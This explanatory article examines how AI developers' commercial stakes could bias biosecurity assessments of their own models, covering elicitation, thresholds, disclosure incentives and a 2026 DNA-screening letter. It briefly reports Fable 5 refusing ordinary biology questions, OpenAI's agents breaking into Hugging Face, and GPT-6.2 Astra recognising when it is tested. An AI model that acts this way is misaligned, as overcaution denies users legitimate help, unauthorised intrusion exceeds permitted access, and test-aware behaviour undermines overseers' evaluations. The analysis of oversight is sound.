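# Commercial Conflicts of Interest in the Biosecurity Assessment of AI Models

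## How AI models are assessed for biological risk, and who has a stake in the result

A biosecurity assessment of an AI model estimates how much the model could help someone cause biological harm, especially by turning a pathogen into a weapon. Most of the models at issue are large general-purpose systems that answer questions in ordinary language, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT models and Google DeepMind's Gemini. A smaller group of specialised models works on protein or gene sequences. The company that built the model controls nearly all of the assessment, from choosing the tests to deciding whether to release the model. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes the current American system as one of voluntary consultations between AI companies and federal officials. It also cites university researchers who complain that developers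 of specialised biological models often release them without basic safety assessments.

The company that assesses a model for biological risk also makes money from that model. This conflict of interest matters more because biologists don't agree on how large the risk is, which leaves a lot to the company's judgment. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, describes this lack of consensus in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence*. Bettelheim and Owens cite a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% of whom thought that AI already makes the development of a biological weapon meaningfully more likely, or will within two to three years.

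### One assessment from start to finish

An assessment starts with a description of the attacker and the help they lack. A lone amateur, a terrorist group and a state laboratory need very different help. A model that explains the basics well may matter a great deal to the amateur and not at all to the state laboratory, so the choice of attacker partly determines the result. No company can test for everything. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to AISI's RFI on Safety Considerations* (2024), a submission to the US government's AI safety institute about specialised biological models, recommended starting with abilities that could enable harm on the scale of a pandemic. The developer decides what to test for, usually after talking to outside biologists and government officials.

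Next the developer picks the tests. The cheapest are question benchmarks, which measure what a model knows using fixed sets of questions with known answers. In expert probing, often called red teaming, specialists question the model at length and judge whether its help would be useful in practice. The most expensive tests are trials in which one group of people works on a task with the model and another works without it. The difference between the groups is the uplift, which is how much better people do with an AI model than with the resources they would otherwise have, usually the internet. Anthropic uses the word in this sense to mean help that a malicious actor could not have got from other sources, such as search engines.

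The same trial result can be reported accurately in very different ways. In a hypothetical trial, 10 of 50 volunteers complete a harmless laboratory exercise with the internet alone, and 15 of 50 complete it with the model as well. The uplift is 10 percentage points, which means the model's users succeeded 50% more often. But with groups this small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about minus 7 to plus 27 points, so chance could explain the whole gap. A writer could accurately report either "no statistically significant uplift" or "a 50% increase in success". Someone also has to decide which tools the comparison group may use. If its members may use last year's AI models as well as a search engine, the trial measures marginal risk, meaning the risk the new model adds to that from existing tools, which will usually be smaller than the uplift over the internet alone.

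None of these tests directly measures whether someone could build a biological weapon with a model's help. Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biology at the think tank RAND, told The Irish Times that nobody can test biology "end to end", because nobody can let a volunteer build a weapon. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, an organisation that evaluates models, said in the same article that detecting a jump in biological ability would typically take slow and costly experiments in a physical laboratory. Assessors therefore always have to infer the risk from substitute measures, which the developer chooses.

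The next step is elicitation, in which testers try to draw out a model's best performance. A model trained to refuse dangerous questions will do badly on them regardless of what it knows, so testers want a version without refusals. They also want to give it good instructions, useful software and several attempts at each task. A low score caused by weak elicitation looks the same as one caused by a lack of ability. High scores are much easier to interpret, because a model is very unlikely to pass a well-made test by accident. The developer's staff decide how much effort to put into elicitation and how much outside testers may do.

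The developer now compares the results with a capability threshold, a level of ability above which its own policy, or in some places the law, requires stronger safeguards. Developers tend to define these thresholds in words, such as "significant uplift", rather than as test scores, so people at the company have to decide whether the evidence as a whole meets them. They sometimes reach a conclusion that is inconvenient for the company. For example, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic found in its own tests that Fable 5, then its most capable model, could give a would-be weapon maker "significant uplift".

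After a verdict of that kind, the company chooses its safeguards, the measures that limit misuse, and again decides how strict to be. Anthropic equipped Fable 5 with classifiers, small AI systems that flag risky requests, and sent flagged requests to an older, less capable model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also run trusted access programmes, which give advanced abilities only to vetted users. It is hard to tell a researcher from an attacker. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had disrupted five potential cases of people using its models in ways that could support biological weapons development. Bettelheim and Owens report that the company found intent difficult to establish, since sophisticated users can hide their motives.

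The developer also decides whether to release a model. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* summarises the prospectus that Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public. In the prospectus, the company told investors that it regularly makes judgment calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and that it cannot guarantee it will correctly identify the abilities it ought to restrict. Governments can intervene after a company has decided to launch a model. In June 2026, Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5 in response to a US export control order.

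Last, the developer writes the system card, a report on the model's abilities, tests and safeguards. The developer has good reason to omit some test questions and answers, because they are information hazards, meaning true information that could help someone cause harm if published. But readers can't tell whether an omission protects the public or the company. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) found "systemic opacity in key areas" across the AI industry, though this finding is not specific to biology.

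### What counts as a conflict of interest

A conflict of interest is a situation in which a secondary interest, such as revenue, could unduly influence a judgment that should serve a primary one, such as public safety. It arises from a person's position. A scientist who owns shares in an AI developer has a conflict as soon as she is assigned to grade its model's answers on a biology test, even if every grade she gives is correct.

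Bias skews an evaluator's judgment, sometimes without her knowing it. For example, she may keep giving borderline answers the lower mark because a low total would let the launch go ahead. An honest error, such as a software fault that cuts off the model's longer answers, can also lower the total, but it would do so even at an organization with no commercial stake in the result. Fraud requires intent, as when an evaluator deletes the runs in which the model did well and presents the rest as the full set.

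In these examples, the biased, mistaken and fraudulent tests all produce a score that is too low, so a single low score is very little help in telling which of them happened. Many assessments together should show a difference, because honest errors should fall on both sides of the true value, while bias should keep pushing scores in the same direction, and more strongly where more money is at stake. Finding a conflict of interest is therefore the start of an inquiry, which needs comparisons before it can conclude anything. Interests other than money from selling models can also distort a judgment. An organisation whose grants depend on public concern about biological weapons has a secondary interest too, which favours higher estimates of risk.

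### Developers, contractors and outsiders

A first-party assessment is one that the developer carries out itself. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024), part of a report by the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, notes in favor of this approach that developers have the best access to the relevant material and that internal evaluation was, at the time, more mature than independent evaluation. Some trade groups also told the agency that forcing companies to publish internal assessments would make those assessments less thorough. NTIA nevertheless concluded that self-assessment is unlikely to be enough, since companies may be more lenient with themselves than outsiders would be. In its comment to the agency, the engineering association IEEE called letting developers certify their own software "a clear conflict of interest".

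A third-party assessment comes from a body independent of the developer, such as a government institute or a university group that takes no money from the company. Even so, pre-release testing, in which outsiders examine a model the public cannot yet use, requires access from the developer, which can refuse unless a law compels it. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security suggested that government or a third-party provider could offer a standard set of tests, so that companies would not each have to design their own and competitors would be treated alike. The developer might still run the tests, but it would no longer choose them.

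Second-party assessment, done by a contractor working for the developer, falls between first-party and third-party assessment. According to The Irish Times, AI companies often work with specialist evaluators such as SecureBio and Red Queen Bio. Whether a given evaluation counts as second- or third-party depends on who pays for it, who sets its scope and who controls publication.

The paid contractor is a hard case because there are arguments on both sides. Its biologists' jobs don't require them to hold shares in the developer, they may know more about pathogens than anyone at the company, and their reputation suffers if they miss something obvious. But the contractor works under the auditee-pays model, in which the company being assessed selects and pays its assessor, and can choose a different one next time. A contractor can do its task honestly and still contribute to a misleading result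 if the developer asked it to examine only the part that was likely to look good. The word "external" in a system card therefore indicates who did the work, but not how free they were.

### The money at stake

Anthropic had to disclose its finances in the autumn of 2026 to sell shares, so outsiders can measure its financial stake. International Business Times Australia's *When Is Anthropic's IPO?* puts its revenue for the first half of the year at $16.3 billion, up from about $1.2 billion a year earlier. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), citing a later version of the filing, reports $16.96 billion for the third quarter alone. Anthropic has also committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months. Many of these costs are fixed, while its customers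 mostly pay by use. The company warned investors that slower growth could leave it short of cash, according to NDTV Profit's summary.

The cost of a delayed launch can only be estimated. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about $184 million a day. If a new model raised sales by a tenth, a figure assumed here only to show the scale, a month's delay would cost about $550 million in revenue, close to the company's $567 million operating loss for the whole quarter. The one real interruption of 2026 seems to have been milder. Anthropic's two best models were off the market from mid-June until about the start of July, soon after their release, and the company still made an operating profit of $974 million in the quarter that ended in June. A pause of less than three weeks was evidently bearable, but a pause of several months might not be, especially if customers got used to a competitor's model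 in that time.

Shareholders also have a stake. Anthropic's offering in November 2026 raised $81.3 billion. At the offer price of $83, the company was worth about $1.1 trillion on the shares then outstanding, so a 1 per cent change in the share price would change its value by about $11 billion. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the shares opened at $111.50 and were trading around $95 by mid-afternoon. Employees, presumably including those who run the biological tests, also hold shares and could sell some of them from the first day.

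Anthropic's structure reduces some of this pressure. The seven co-founders control 50.1% of the vote through a single special share, a separate trust elects four of the seven directors, and public shareholders cannot outvote either. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said on the day of the listing that the company would "not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, but so far this is only a promise. The voting rules protect against impatient investors, but they do less about the interests of the founders, whose wealth also depends on the share price.

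Other AI companies have similar commercial interests, though Anthropic has the most detailed public figures. SpaceX, which owns the maker of the Grok models, raised $75 billion in its own offering in June. Google builds competing models and also holds a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* describes a tension central to AI companies generally, which is that their value depends on the spread of a technology they say could do worldwide harm.

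### What safeguards cost

Even if a model launches on time, a finding of high risk means the developer has to pay for safeguards. These include classifiers, which are AI systems that use computing power each time they check a request. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. If screening accounted for one per cent of that, it would have cost about $90 million.

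Wrong refusals probably hurt more. At launch, Fable 5 blocked almost all questions about biology. NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (2026) collected complaints from users who could not get answers about butterflies, mitochondria or open questions in cancer research, and some of them threatened to cancel their subscriptions. Posts on social media can't show how many left, but Anthropic clearly took the problem seriously. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that it changed the rules in August and cut the number of biology questions diverted to a weaker model by about 85% in its own testing. That figure measures the relief to users, but a separate measurement is needed to tell whether dangerous requests now get through more often.

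Safeguards can also put off business customers, many of whom do not want a supplier to store what they type. In its September threat assessment, quoted by Bettelheim and Owens, Anthropic called data retention necessary for spotting misuse in biology. Yet in *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic offers eligible customers the newer model with no data retention until a system that stores the data on the customer's side is ready. The two positions may be compatible if Anthropic knows well who its eligible customers are, but safety and sales considerations still favor different retention settings.

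### The ability under test is also for sale

In biology, unlike most other dangerous subjects, developers want to sell exactly the ability they are testing for. The Irish Times reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all hope their systems will speed up drug discovery and disease research. At a company event on science in June 2026, Amodei spoke about building on pharmaceutical firms' existing safety protocols, and Anthropic has since set up an access programme for biology with the US government. Google DeepMind makes AlphaFold, a specialised system that predicts protein structures.

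The staff who write up the results may therefore be reporting the same score to two audiences. A drug company can take a high score on a test of laboratory problem-solving as evidence that the model is worth paying for, while a biosecurity official can take it as evidence that the model may need restrictions. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security made this point about specialised models, noting that a test of how well a model helps vaccine designers anticipate changes in a virus also measures how useful it would be to someone who wanted to cause harm. The Center saw this overlap as an opportunity, and proposed that developers use their ordinary performance tests to assess risk wherever possible. Companies already have good reason to run those tests well, so this would partly address the problem of testers not trying hard enough to draw out a model's abilities.

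The public has an interest in the same ability. Developing a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it is meant to stop, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came out of research on snake venom. Constantin gives both as examples of work that looks suspicious from a distance. An assessment that overrates the danger will block researchers doing this kind of work, and patients will wait longer for treatments. In *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, a guest post for Cremieux, an anonymous biologist argues that strong claims of biological risk based on weak public evidence could bring in regulation that holds back new therapies for decades. This is an opinion, and the loss is as hard to measure as the risk. But the highest estimate of danger does not necessarily serve the public best, and a developer who argues for looser safeguards may be right even though it would profit from them.

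## The theory of how incentives could bias the assessment

A company that releases a dangerous model keeps the revenue, while most of any harm falls on people who never did business with it. Economists call such harm to outsiders an externality. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) concludes that, because of this, AI companies will probably spend too little on preventing it. A disaster could cost more than a company and its insurers can pay, and future generations cannot penalise anyone for it.

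### How much risk a developer would accept

Suppose that releasing a model earns the developer B and has a probability p of leading to a catastrophe that costs society H. The developer bears only a share h of that cost, through lawsuits, lost customers and other losses, so its expected loss is p × h × H. A developer that considered only its own finances would release the model if B exceeded this loss, so it would tolerate any probability up to B/(hH). Society bears all of H, but it also gains benefits worth E that the developer can't charge for, such as faster medical research. Society should therefore tolerate a probability of up to (B + E)/H.

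Suppose, with invented numbers, that B is $1 billion, E is $4 billion, H is $1 trillion and h is 1%. The developer would accept a risk of up to 10%, but society would accept only up to 0.5%. If a model's risk lies between those two figures, releasing it benefits the developer but leaves society as a whole worse off.

The size of the gap depends heavily on h, the developer's share of the harm. In this example the two limits are equal when h is 20%, because the developer also collects 20% of the benefits. If h were higher, the developer would be too cautious. At 100% it would tolerate a risk of only 0.1%, and would hold back some models that would do more good than harm. The theory therefore predicts recklessness only where a company's share of the harm is smaller than its share of the benefits, which seems very likely for a pandemic. A company whose leaders care about strangers will also behave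 as if h were higher than its financial losses alone would suggest.

Competition increases the risk of bias in two ways. First, a late launch may lose customers for good, which raises B. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, Fortune (2026) reported that experts thought no company could credibly slow down alone, because it would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals. Second, a rival gives the developer an argument for a lower p. If a competitor is about to release a similar model, an attacker could use that one, so the developer's own release adds little risk. Every company can make this argument about every other, but doing so does not reduce their combined risk.

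### What raises the developer's share of the harm

Reputation raises h, but less than one might expect. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), Cristian Trout, who works for an AI insurer, argues that markets discipline companies fairly well when a product hurts its own buyers, but much less well when it hurts bystanders, as a biological attack would. He also expects that an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island, the American reactor accident of 1979, would damage the reputation of the whole AI industry. Some of the damage from a careless company's mistake would then fall on careful companies, so the careless one would bear less of it.

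Staff can raise h too. Skilled AI researchers are hard to replace, and California, where many of them work, doesn't enforce clauses that bar people from joining a competitor. Trout notes how much power this gave OpenAI's employees in 2023, when more than 700 of them threatened to quit after the board removed Sam Altman as chief executive. But they used that power to get Altman back, so it doesn't necessarily make a company more cautious, and employees with shares also gain from B. Still, they and their families would face a pandemic like everyone else, a harm that doesn't appear in the company's accounts.

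Bankruptcy limits legal liability as a remedy. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) analysed people and companies that can cause more damage than they can pay for. A person with $30,000 treats an accident that would cost $100,000 exactly like one that would cost $30,000, because they lose everything in both cases. He also gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets, which might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses and spend too little on its safety.

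In the model, a company that can lose at most A will accept a probability of catastrophe as high as B/A, however large the harm. In the example above, a developer that could pay at most $20 billion would accept a 5% risk, even if the harm were ten times larger.

Insurance doesn't raise this cap very far. Shavell shows that companies with few assets have little reason to buy full cover. Seven-tenths of the premium on a $100,000 policy would pay for losses that the person with $30,000 would never have borne anyway. Trout estimates that one company can buy at most about $20 billion of commercial insurance, and finds that existing policies leave the economy largely uninsured against AI catastrophes. His earlier *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes a legal cap on what developers owe after such a catastrophe, on the grounds that insolvency caps it in practice and an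 explicit limit would make the risk insurable. He has a professional interest in insurance for AI, though he reports that his employer did not fund the 2025 study.

Trout judged in 2025 that a sudden bill of $20 billion would plausibly bankrupt the smaller AI companies, with Anthropic, then worth about $60 billion, as a possible exception. That estimate is now out of date, because Anthropic's share sale valued the company at $1.1 trillion, and shareholders could lose all of that even if no victim were compensated. Suppose investigators had a one in ten chance of tracing an attack to the company's model, and the shares would then become worthless. The expected loss would be $110 billion, and with B still at $1 billion the company would tolerate a risk of about 0.9%, which isn't far from society's 0.5%. But for a pandemic that cost $10 trillion, society's limit would fall to 0.05% while the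 company's stayed at 0.9%. So a high share price probably does a lot to align the company's interests with everyone else's for moderate disasters, but much less for the worst ones.

The type of liability also matters. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it was careless. Shavell finds that the negligence rule gives companies a stronger incentive to be careful, because enough care frees them from liability. For an AI developer, a documented biosecurity assessment would be obvious evidence of care. The developer therefore has a good reason to carry one out, but also a reason to prefer an assessment that looks thorough and finds little, because a written warning from before the launch would be very useful to a plaintiff.

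### How a score can shift without a lie

Developers have an interest in scores that fall below a capability threshold, because a result above it means expensive safeguards. A higher tolerance for risk than society's would not by itself require a company to distort its tests, since the company could publish an alarming result and release the model anyway.

Suppose the threshold is a score of 50 and the model's true ability is 52, which means the model has crossed it. Each test has a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, so about two-thirds of results fall within 3 points of the true ability. The table gives the chance that the developer will wrongly conclude that the model is below the threshold, assuming that errors follow the usual bell curve and are independent from test to test.

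| What the developer reports | Chance of a score below 50 |
|---|---|
| One fair test | 25% |
| The average of three fair tests | 12% |
| The lowest of three fair tests | 58% |
| One test with elicitation weaker by 4 points | 75% |
| The average of three tests with that weaker elicitation | 88% |

A team can get the same result as reporting the lowest of three scores without intending to. Suppose the first test gives 53. Someone reasonably suspects a software fault, since these are common, so the team checks the setup and reruns the test. Nobody would have checked if the first score had been 49. A team that reruns the test whenever the score is above the threshold, up to three tests in total, ends up below the threshold 58% of the time. Each check is defensible, and the team can truthfully report the score from its final test. The effect is smaller if the tests share most of their errors,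 for instance because they use the same questions and graders.

Weak elicitation does more damage and is harder to notice. If testers run short of time before a launch, the model's measured ability might be 48 instead of 52. More testing then makes a wrong verdict more likely. Averaging three fair tests cuts the chance of a wrong verdict from 25% to 12%, but averaging three poorly elicited tests raises it from 75% to 88%, because the average tends to fall closer to the wrong number. A developer can therefore publish a large, careful and repeatable set of tests that all understate the model's ability.

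The team can also move a threshold that is defined in words. If it decides which score meets the threshold only after seeing the results, and chooses 54 instead of 50, a fair test will produce a score below the threshold 75% of the time, the same rate as with the weaker elicitation.

All of this works in the other direction too. If a model's true ability is 48, below the threshold, a team that reports the highest of three fair scores will place it above the threshold 58% of the time. A team might do so out of caution, since missing a dangerous model is usually worse than a false alarm, or because a frightening score makes the product look powerful.

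Readers can't tell from one published score which procedure produced it. Outside testers don't automatically solve this. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information. They propose audits in which the auditors choose the measures and criteria. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI systems and would probably get more work under such a regime, but the arithmetic above supports their point regardless. Someone other than the developer needs to know how many tests there were and how hard the testers tried.

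### Why silence is hard to interpret

According to a well-known economic argument, these incentives should not worry the public much, because companies will reveal what they know without being forced to. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of it in 1981. The argument holds only if a company can prove its claims at little cost and buyers know the company has the information.

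If every model had a danger score between 0 and 100, all equally likely and known only to its developer, readers would assume an average score of 50 when no developer published. Developers with scores below 50 would therefore publish them. Readers would then assume that the undisclosed scores averaged 75, so developers with scores between 50 and 75 would publish as well. This process, which economists call unravelling, would continue until only a developer with the worst possible score had nothing to gain from publishing. Readers could then treat silence as bad news, and a law that forced disclosure would add almost nothing.

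The argument fails in biosecurity because silence can have an innocent explanation. A responsible developer should withhold information hazards even if its model is quite safe. Suppose that a fifth of developers have a genuine reason to publish nothing, and that readers can't tell which ones. The unravelling then stops at a score of about 69. Every developer above that level stays silent, and readers assume a score of 69 for every silent developer, because the silent group includes many harmless models. A model with a score of 90 therefore looks much safer than it is. In this example, a little over half of the silent developers are silent only to hide a bad score.

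This calculation assumes that genuine excuses are equally common at every level of danger, which is probably too generous. The more a model knows about pathogens, the more of its answers are hazardous, so the excuse is most plausible when the result is most worrying. Silence is therefore somewhat stronger evidence of danger than the example implies, though still far from proof.

Concern about information hazards also doesn't justify every omission, since it is hard to see how an attacker could use the number of test runs or the highest possible score on a grading scale. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a research institute's analysis of eight companies, argues that information hazards are "unlikely to be the full story", because developers often leave out such harmless details. This claim needs to be checked against the system cards themselves.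 Epoch AI also thinks that companies have an incentive to underreport dangerous abilities or to test for them too little, since a worrying result brings more safety requirements.

A deeper problem with applying Grossman and Milgrom here is that they assume buyers care about what the seller might be hiding. Somebody shopping for a washing machine will avoid a manufacturer that won't disclose its breakdown rate. But a drug company that buys access to an AI model would suffer no more from a pandemic than its competitors would, and it may even prefer the model with the highest biology scores. The pressure to disclose therefore has to come from officials, investors, staff or the public, who often have less immediate leverage over a company than its customers do.

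An auditor could restore part of the argument. Brundage and colleagues want independent experts to examine confidential material and publish only their conclusions. An expert who had read the withheld questions could confirm that they were hazardous, so a company with a good reason for withholding them could prove it. If a company refused such an audit, its silence would be much more informative than silence is now.

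### The charge that developers exaggerate

Some critics think the bias runs the other way, and that developers overstate the danger of their own products. They suspect that developers do this partly to advertise, since a model that might help build a weapon sounds very capable. They also suspect that developers want frightened lawmakers to pass rules that large companies can afford and small rivals can't, or that make it impossible to release open models, which anyone can download and modify. And if lawmakers worry about the DNA that an attacker would have to buy, they may put the legal duties on the companies that sell it rather than on AI developers.

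In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators. A month later Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a similar accusation about an Anthropic report on AI-assisted hacking and said open models were the target. Unlike the anonymous biologist who wrote for Cremieux, neither man was talking specifically about biology.

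Dario Amodei answered Sacks within days. He pointed out that Anthropic had supported exempting companies with revenue below $500 million from California's law on advanced AI, and that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers. This is a good answer to the claim about start-ups, but it doesn't settle the question of open models, since the exemption doesn't cover large companies that release them.

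The developers also reply more generally that a company can be careful without losing its market only under common rules. According to Fortune, the labs wanted neutral, government-backed guidance that would hold every company to the same rules at the same time. The externality model supports their argument, because a rule that binds everyone removes the penalty for going slowly. But a company that wanted to burden its rivals would make the same request, so one has to look at who would bear the burden of the proposed rule to tell the two motives apart.

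The same test applies to a developer's own findings. A chief executive can warn about biological weapons in an interview without hurting the business, but a formal verdict that a model has crossed a threshold leads to safeguards that annoy customers, as those on Anthropic's Fable 5 did. Annoying customers in this way makes it less likely that the verdict was pure exaggeration for publicity. It doesn't rule out a commercial motive, since a reputation for caution may attract business and government customers.

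A developer can also take precautions on little evidence of danger without exaggerating the danger. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it applied stronger protections because it could not clearly rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training obtain weapons. Epoch AI concluded that existing tests did not provide strong evidence that such models enable amateurs to build biological weapons, but it considered Anthropic's decision largely justified because the tests could not exclude the possibility either. A critic who treats every precaution as a claim of proven danger will think developers are exaggerating when they are only uncertain.

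### The open letter of June 2026

The best recent test of these suspicions is the Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), an open letter of 4 June. Amodei, Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI signed it, along with more than a hundred other people. They asked Congress to require companies that make DNA to order, and companies that make the equipment, to check each request for dangerous sequences, verify that the customer is legitimate, and keep records so that investigators could trace a threat to its source. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), a reporter at Fortune, wrote that the chief executives wanted safeguards against "a threat that their own technology has helped create".

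The signatories' wording is surprisingly restrained if their purpose was to frighten people. They called the evidence on present-day threats "genuinely mixed" and wrote that the case for screening doesn't depend on any particular view of AI. Their most striking claim was that AI systems now outperform virologists with doctorates on questions about difficult laboratory procedures. Epoch AI regards the leading virology test as more informative than its competitors, but is still sceptical of inferring real uplift from a question test. The claim is therefore a fair description of test scores, but readers could easily mistake it for a claim about real uplift.

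Some news reports overstated the signatories' letter. The letter described a "real possibility" that knowledge barriers will erode, but Mint's *AI is making bioweapons easier to design* described a petition citing evidence that AI is already eroding them. Semafor reported a call for laws to prevent people from using AI to create biological weapons, although the signatories had asked only for rules on DNA. The companies may therefore have gained publicity from a stronger message than the one they signed. Three weeks later, Ossoff (2026), a US senator, quoted the sentence about eroding barriers in a letter to the White House science office. Gizmodo placed the signatories' letter among several recent steps by OpenAI that seemed intended to associate the company and Altman with responsibility.

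The letter fits poorly with the theory that AI companies want to burden their rivals. The proposed law would impose no duty on any AI developer and would not regulate open models. The letter's signatories include Sayash Kapoor, a co-author of *AI Snake Oil* and a prominent critic of exaggerated claims about AI, and the head of policy at EleutherAI, which builds open models. They would be unlikely to sign a letter they saw as an attack on open research.

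The suspicion that AI companies want to pass their duties on to DNA suppliers is harder to dismiss, because the letter places duties only on those suppliers. But the idea of screening didn't come from the AI companies. DNA manufacturers founded a consortium for voluntary screening in 2009, and Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a screening bill in February 2026, four months before the letter. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that helped organise the letter, argues that two decades of voluntary measures have failed to produce adequate screening. Leaders of the DNA industry also signed the letter, including the chief executives of Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies.

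Large suppliers have a commercial reason to support screening laws. They already pay for screening, so a legal requirement would mainly raise costs for competitors who don't. *Competitive Compliance* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, addresses this concern and argues that uniform standards would prevent established companies from shaping the rules in their own favour. It also points out that several screening tools are free, which should keep costs low for small suppliers. However, the analysis draws on interviews with companies and scientists who had already spoken in favour of screening laws, and a small supplier that opposed them might have described the costs differently.

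OpenAI's behaviour in the same week also weakens the charge that it wants to shift the burden to DNA suppliers. According to Gizmodo, the company published a plan for federal vetting of AI models that was stricter than the one in a recent executive order from President Trump. A company that wanted only DNA suppliers to carry the burden would not have proposed this. But a critic who suspects a plot against smaller rivals would expect OpenAI to request federal vetting. The same evidence can count against one motive and for another, so the claim that "the companies exaggerate" is too vague to test unless the critic names the rule and the company that would benefit from it.

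We can learn fairly little from the letter about how honestly these companies assess their own models. Signing it required almost nothing of them, and none had to reveal or change a test result. One signatory later argued, in The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, that a rule without audits or consequences amounts to a voluntary guideline. He was writing about DNA suppliers, but AI developers who grade their own models are in much the same position.

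The critics and the biosecurity experts have interests of their own. LeCun was a senior executive at a company that had released open models, and Sacks came to the White House from venture capital. The biologist who wrote for Cremieux is anonymous, so readers can't check what he or she stands to gain. A rival with weaker safeguards profits if customers believe that the danger is imaginary. On the other side, the head of Aclid, a company that sells screening software, signed a letter that would make screening compulsory. So did the heads of SecureBio and Red Queen Bio, which AI companies engage to test their models. Christine Wormuth, who leads the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on biological as well as nuclear risks, said the next day that she had signed because screening is a practical way to reduce growing risks. She may well be right, but her organisation would have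 less to do if the risks were shrinking.

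## What developers publish about their biological tests

Outsiders mostly have to judge a biosecurity assessment by what the developer chooses to publish. In 2025 researchers at Epoch AI read the latest model cards from eight companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek. They counted the biological tests in each card, sorted them by type and checked whether a reader could work out what each test measured.

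### Eight developers in 2025 and since

Question benchmarks made up four of Anthropic's ten biological tests for Claude Opus 4 (40%), two of OpenAI's four for o3 and o4-mini (50%), and four of Google DeepMind's five for Gemini 2.5 Pro (80%). Anthropic's share was lower than Google DeepMind's only because Anthropic also ran six tests of other kinds, while Google DeepMind ran one.

Readers can compare benchmark results between companies and over time. But on two of the three most common benchmarks, models were already scoring close to the maximum, so the scores hardly distinguished one model from another. The exception was the Virology Capabilities Test, on which expert virologists with internet access averaged 22% in their own specialities. Epoch AI considers a low benchmark score good evidence that a model adds little risk, but a high one ambiguous. A low score is good evidence only if the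 testers made a strong effort to draw out the model's capabilities.

Meta reported that it had tested its Llama 4 models for biological and similar risks, but the only detail it gave was that the work included red teaming. Epoch AI found no published information on whether xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had run biological tests. xAI came closest, writing in a draft policy that it had "examined utilizing" four such tests. Any of the four companies may have tested its models without publishing anything. The finding is also more than a year old and may not apply to their current models.

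The other four developers have published more since. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on a model for programming, divides its chemical and biological tests into public tests, private tests of dual-use abilities, and private tests of work with harmful agents or stand-ins for them. Google DeepMind has issued a separate safety report for Gemini 3 Pro. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark of how models refuse dangerous biology questions, cites that report alongside the cards of Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic reports chemical and biological tests in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 and concludes that the model's abilities don't exceed those of the company's most capable model. A reader therefore needs the card for that other model to know how dangerous Opus 4.8 might be.

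OpenAI's newest card, from November 2026, covers GPT-6.2 Astra and a lighter model, Sol. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI judged that both reached its High threshold for biological and chemical ability. OpenAI also disclosed that Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, so readers have another reason to want details of how the company ran its tests.

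The largest developers do publish alarming conclusions about their models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had all warned by 2025 that they could not rule out harmful abilities in their models. These warnings are evidence against the suspicion that companies simply hide bad news. Outsiders have much more difficulty checking how the companies reached their conclusions, and Anthropic's most ambitious test of 2025 is an example.

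### A threshold of 125%

Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 includes a paper-only trial of whether the model helped people plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Anthropic compared people who had the model with people who had only the internet, and scored their work against a marking scheme it did not publish. It did publish a threshold of fivefold uplift over the internet group, which it said would indicate "significant additional risk".

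The internet group scored 25%, so a fivefold uplift would have required a score of 125%, as Epoch AI pointed out. If scores were capped at 100%, the largest possible uplift was fourfold, and no model could have reached the threshold, however dangerous it was. The threshold makes sense if the marking scheme allowed scores that high, for instance by giving extra marks for unusually good plans. Anthropic didn't publish the scoring range, so readers can't tell whether any model could have reached the threshold.

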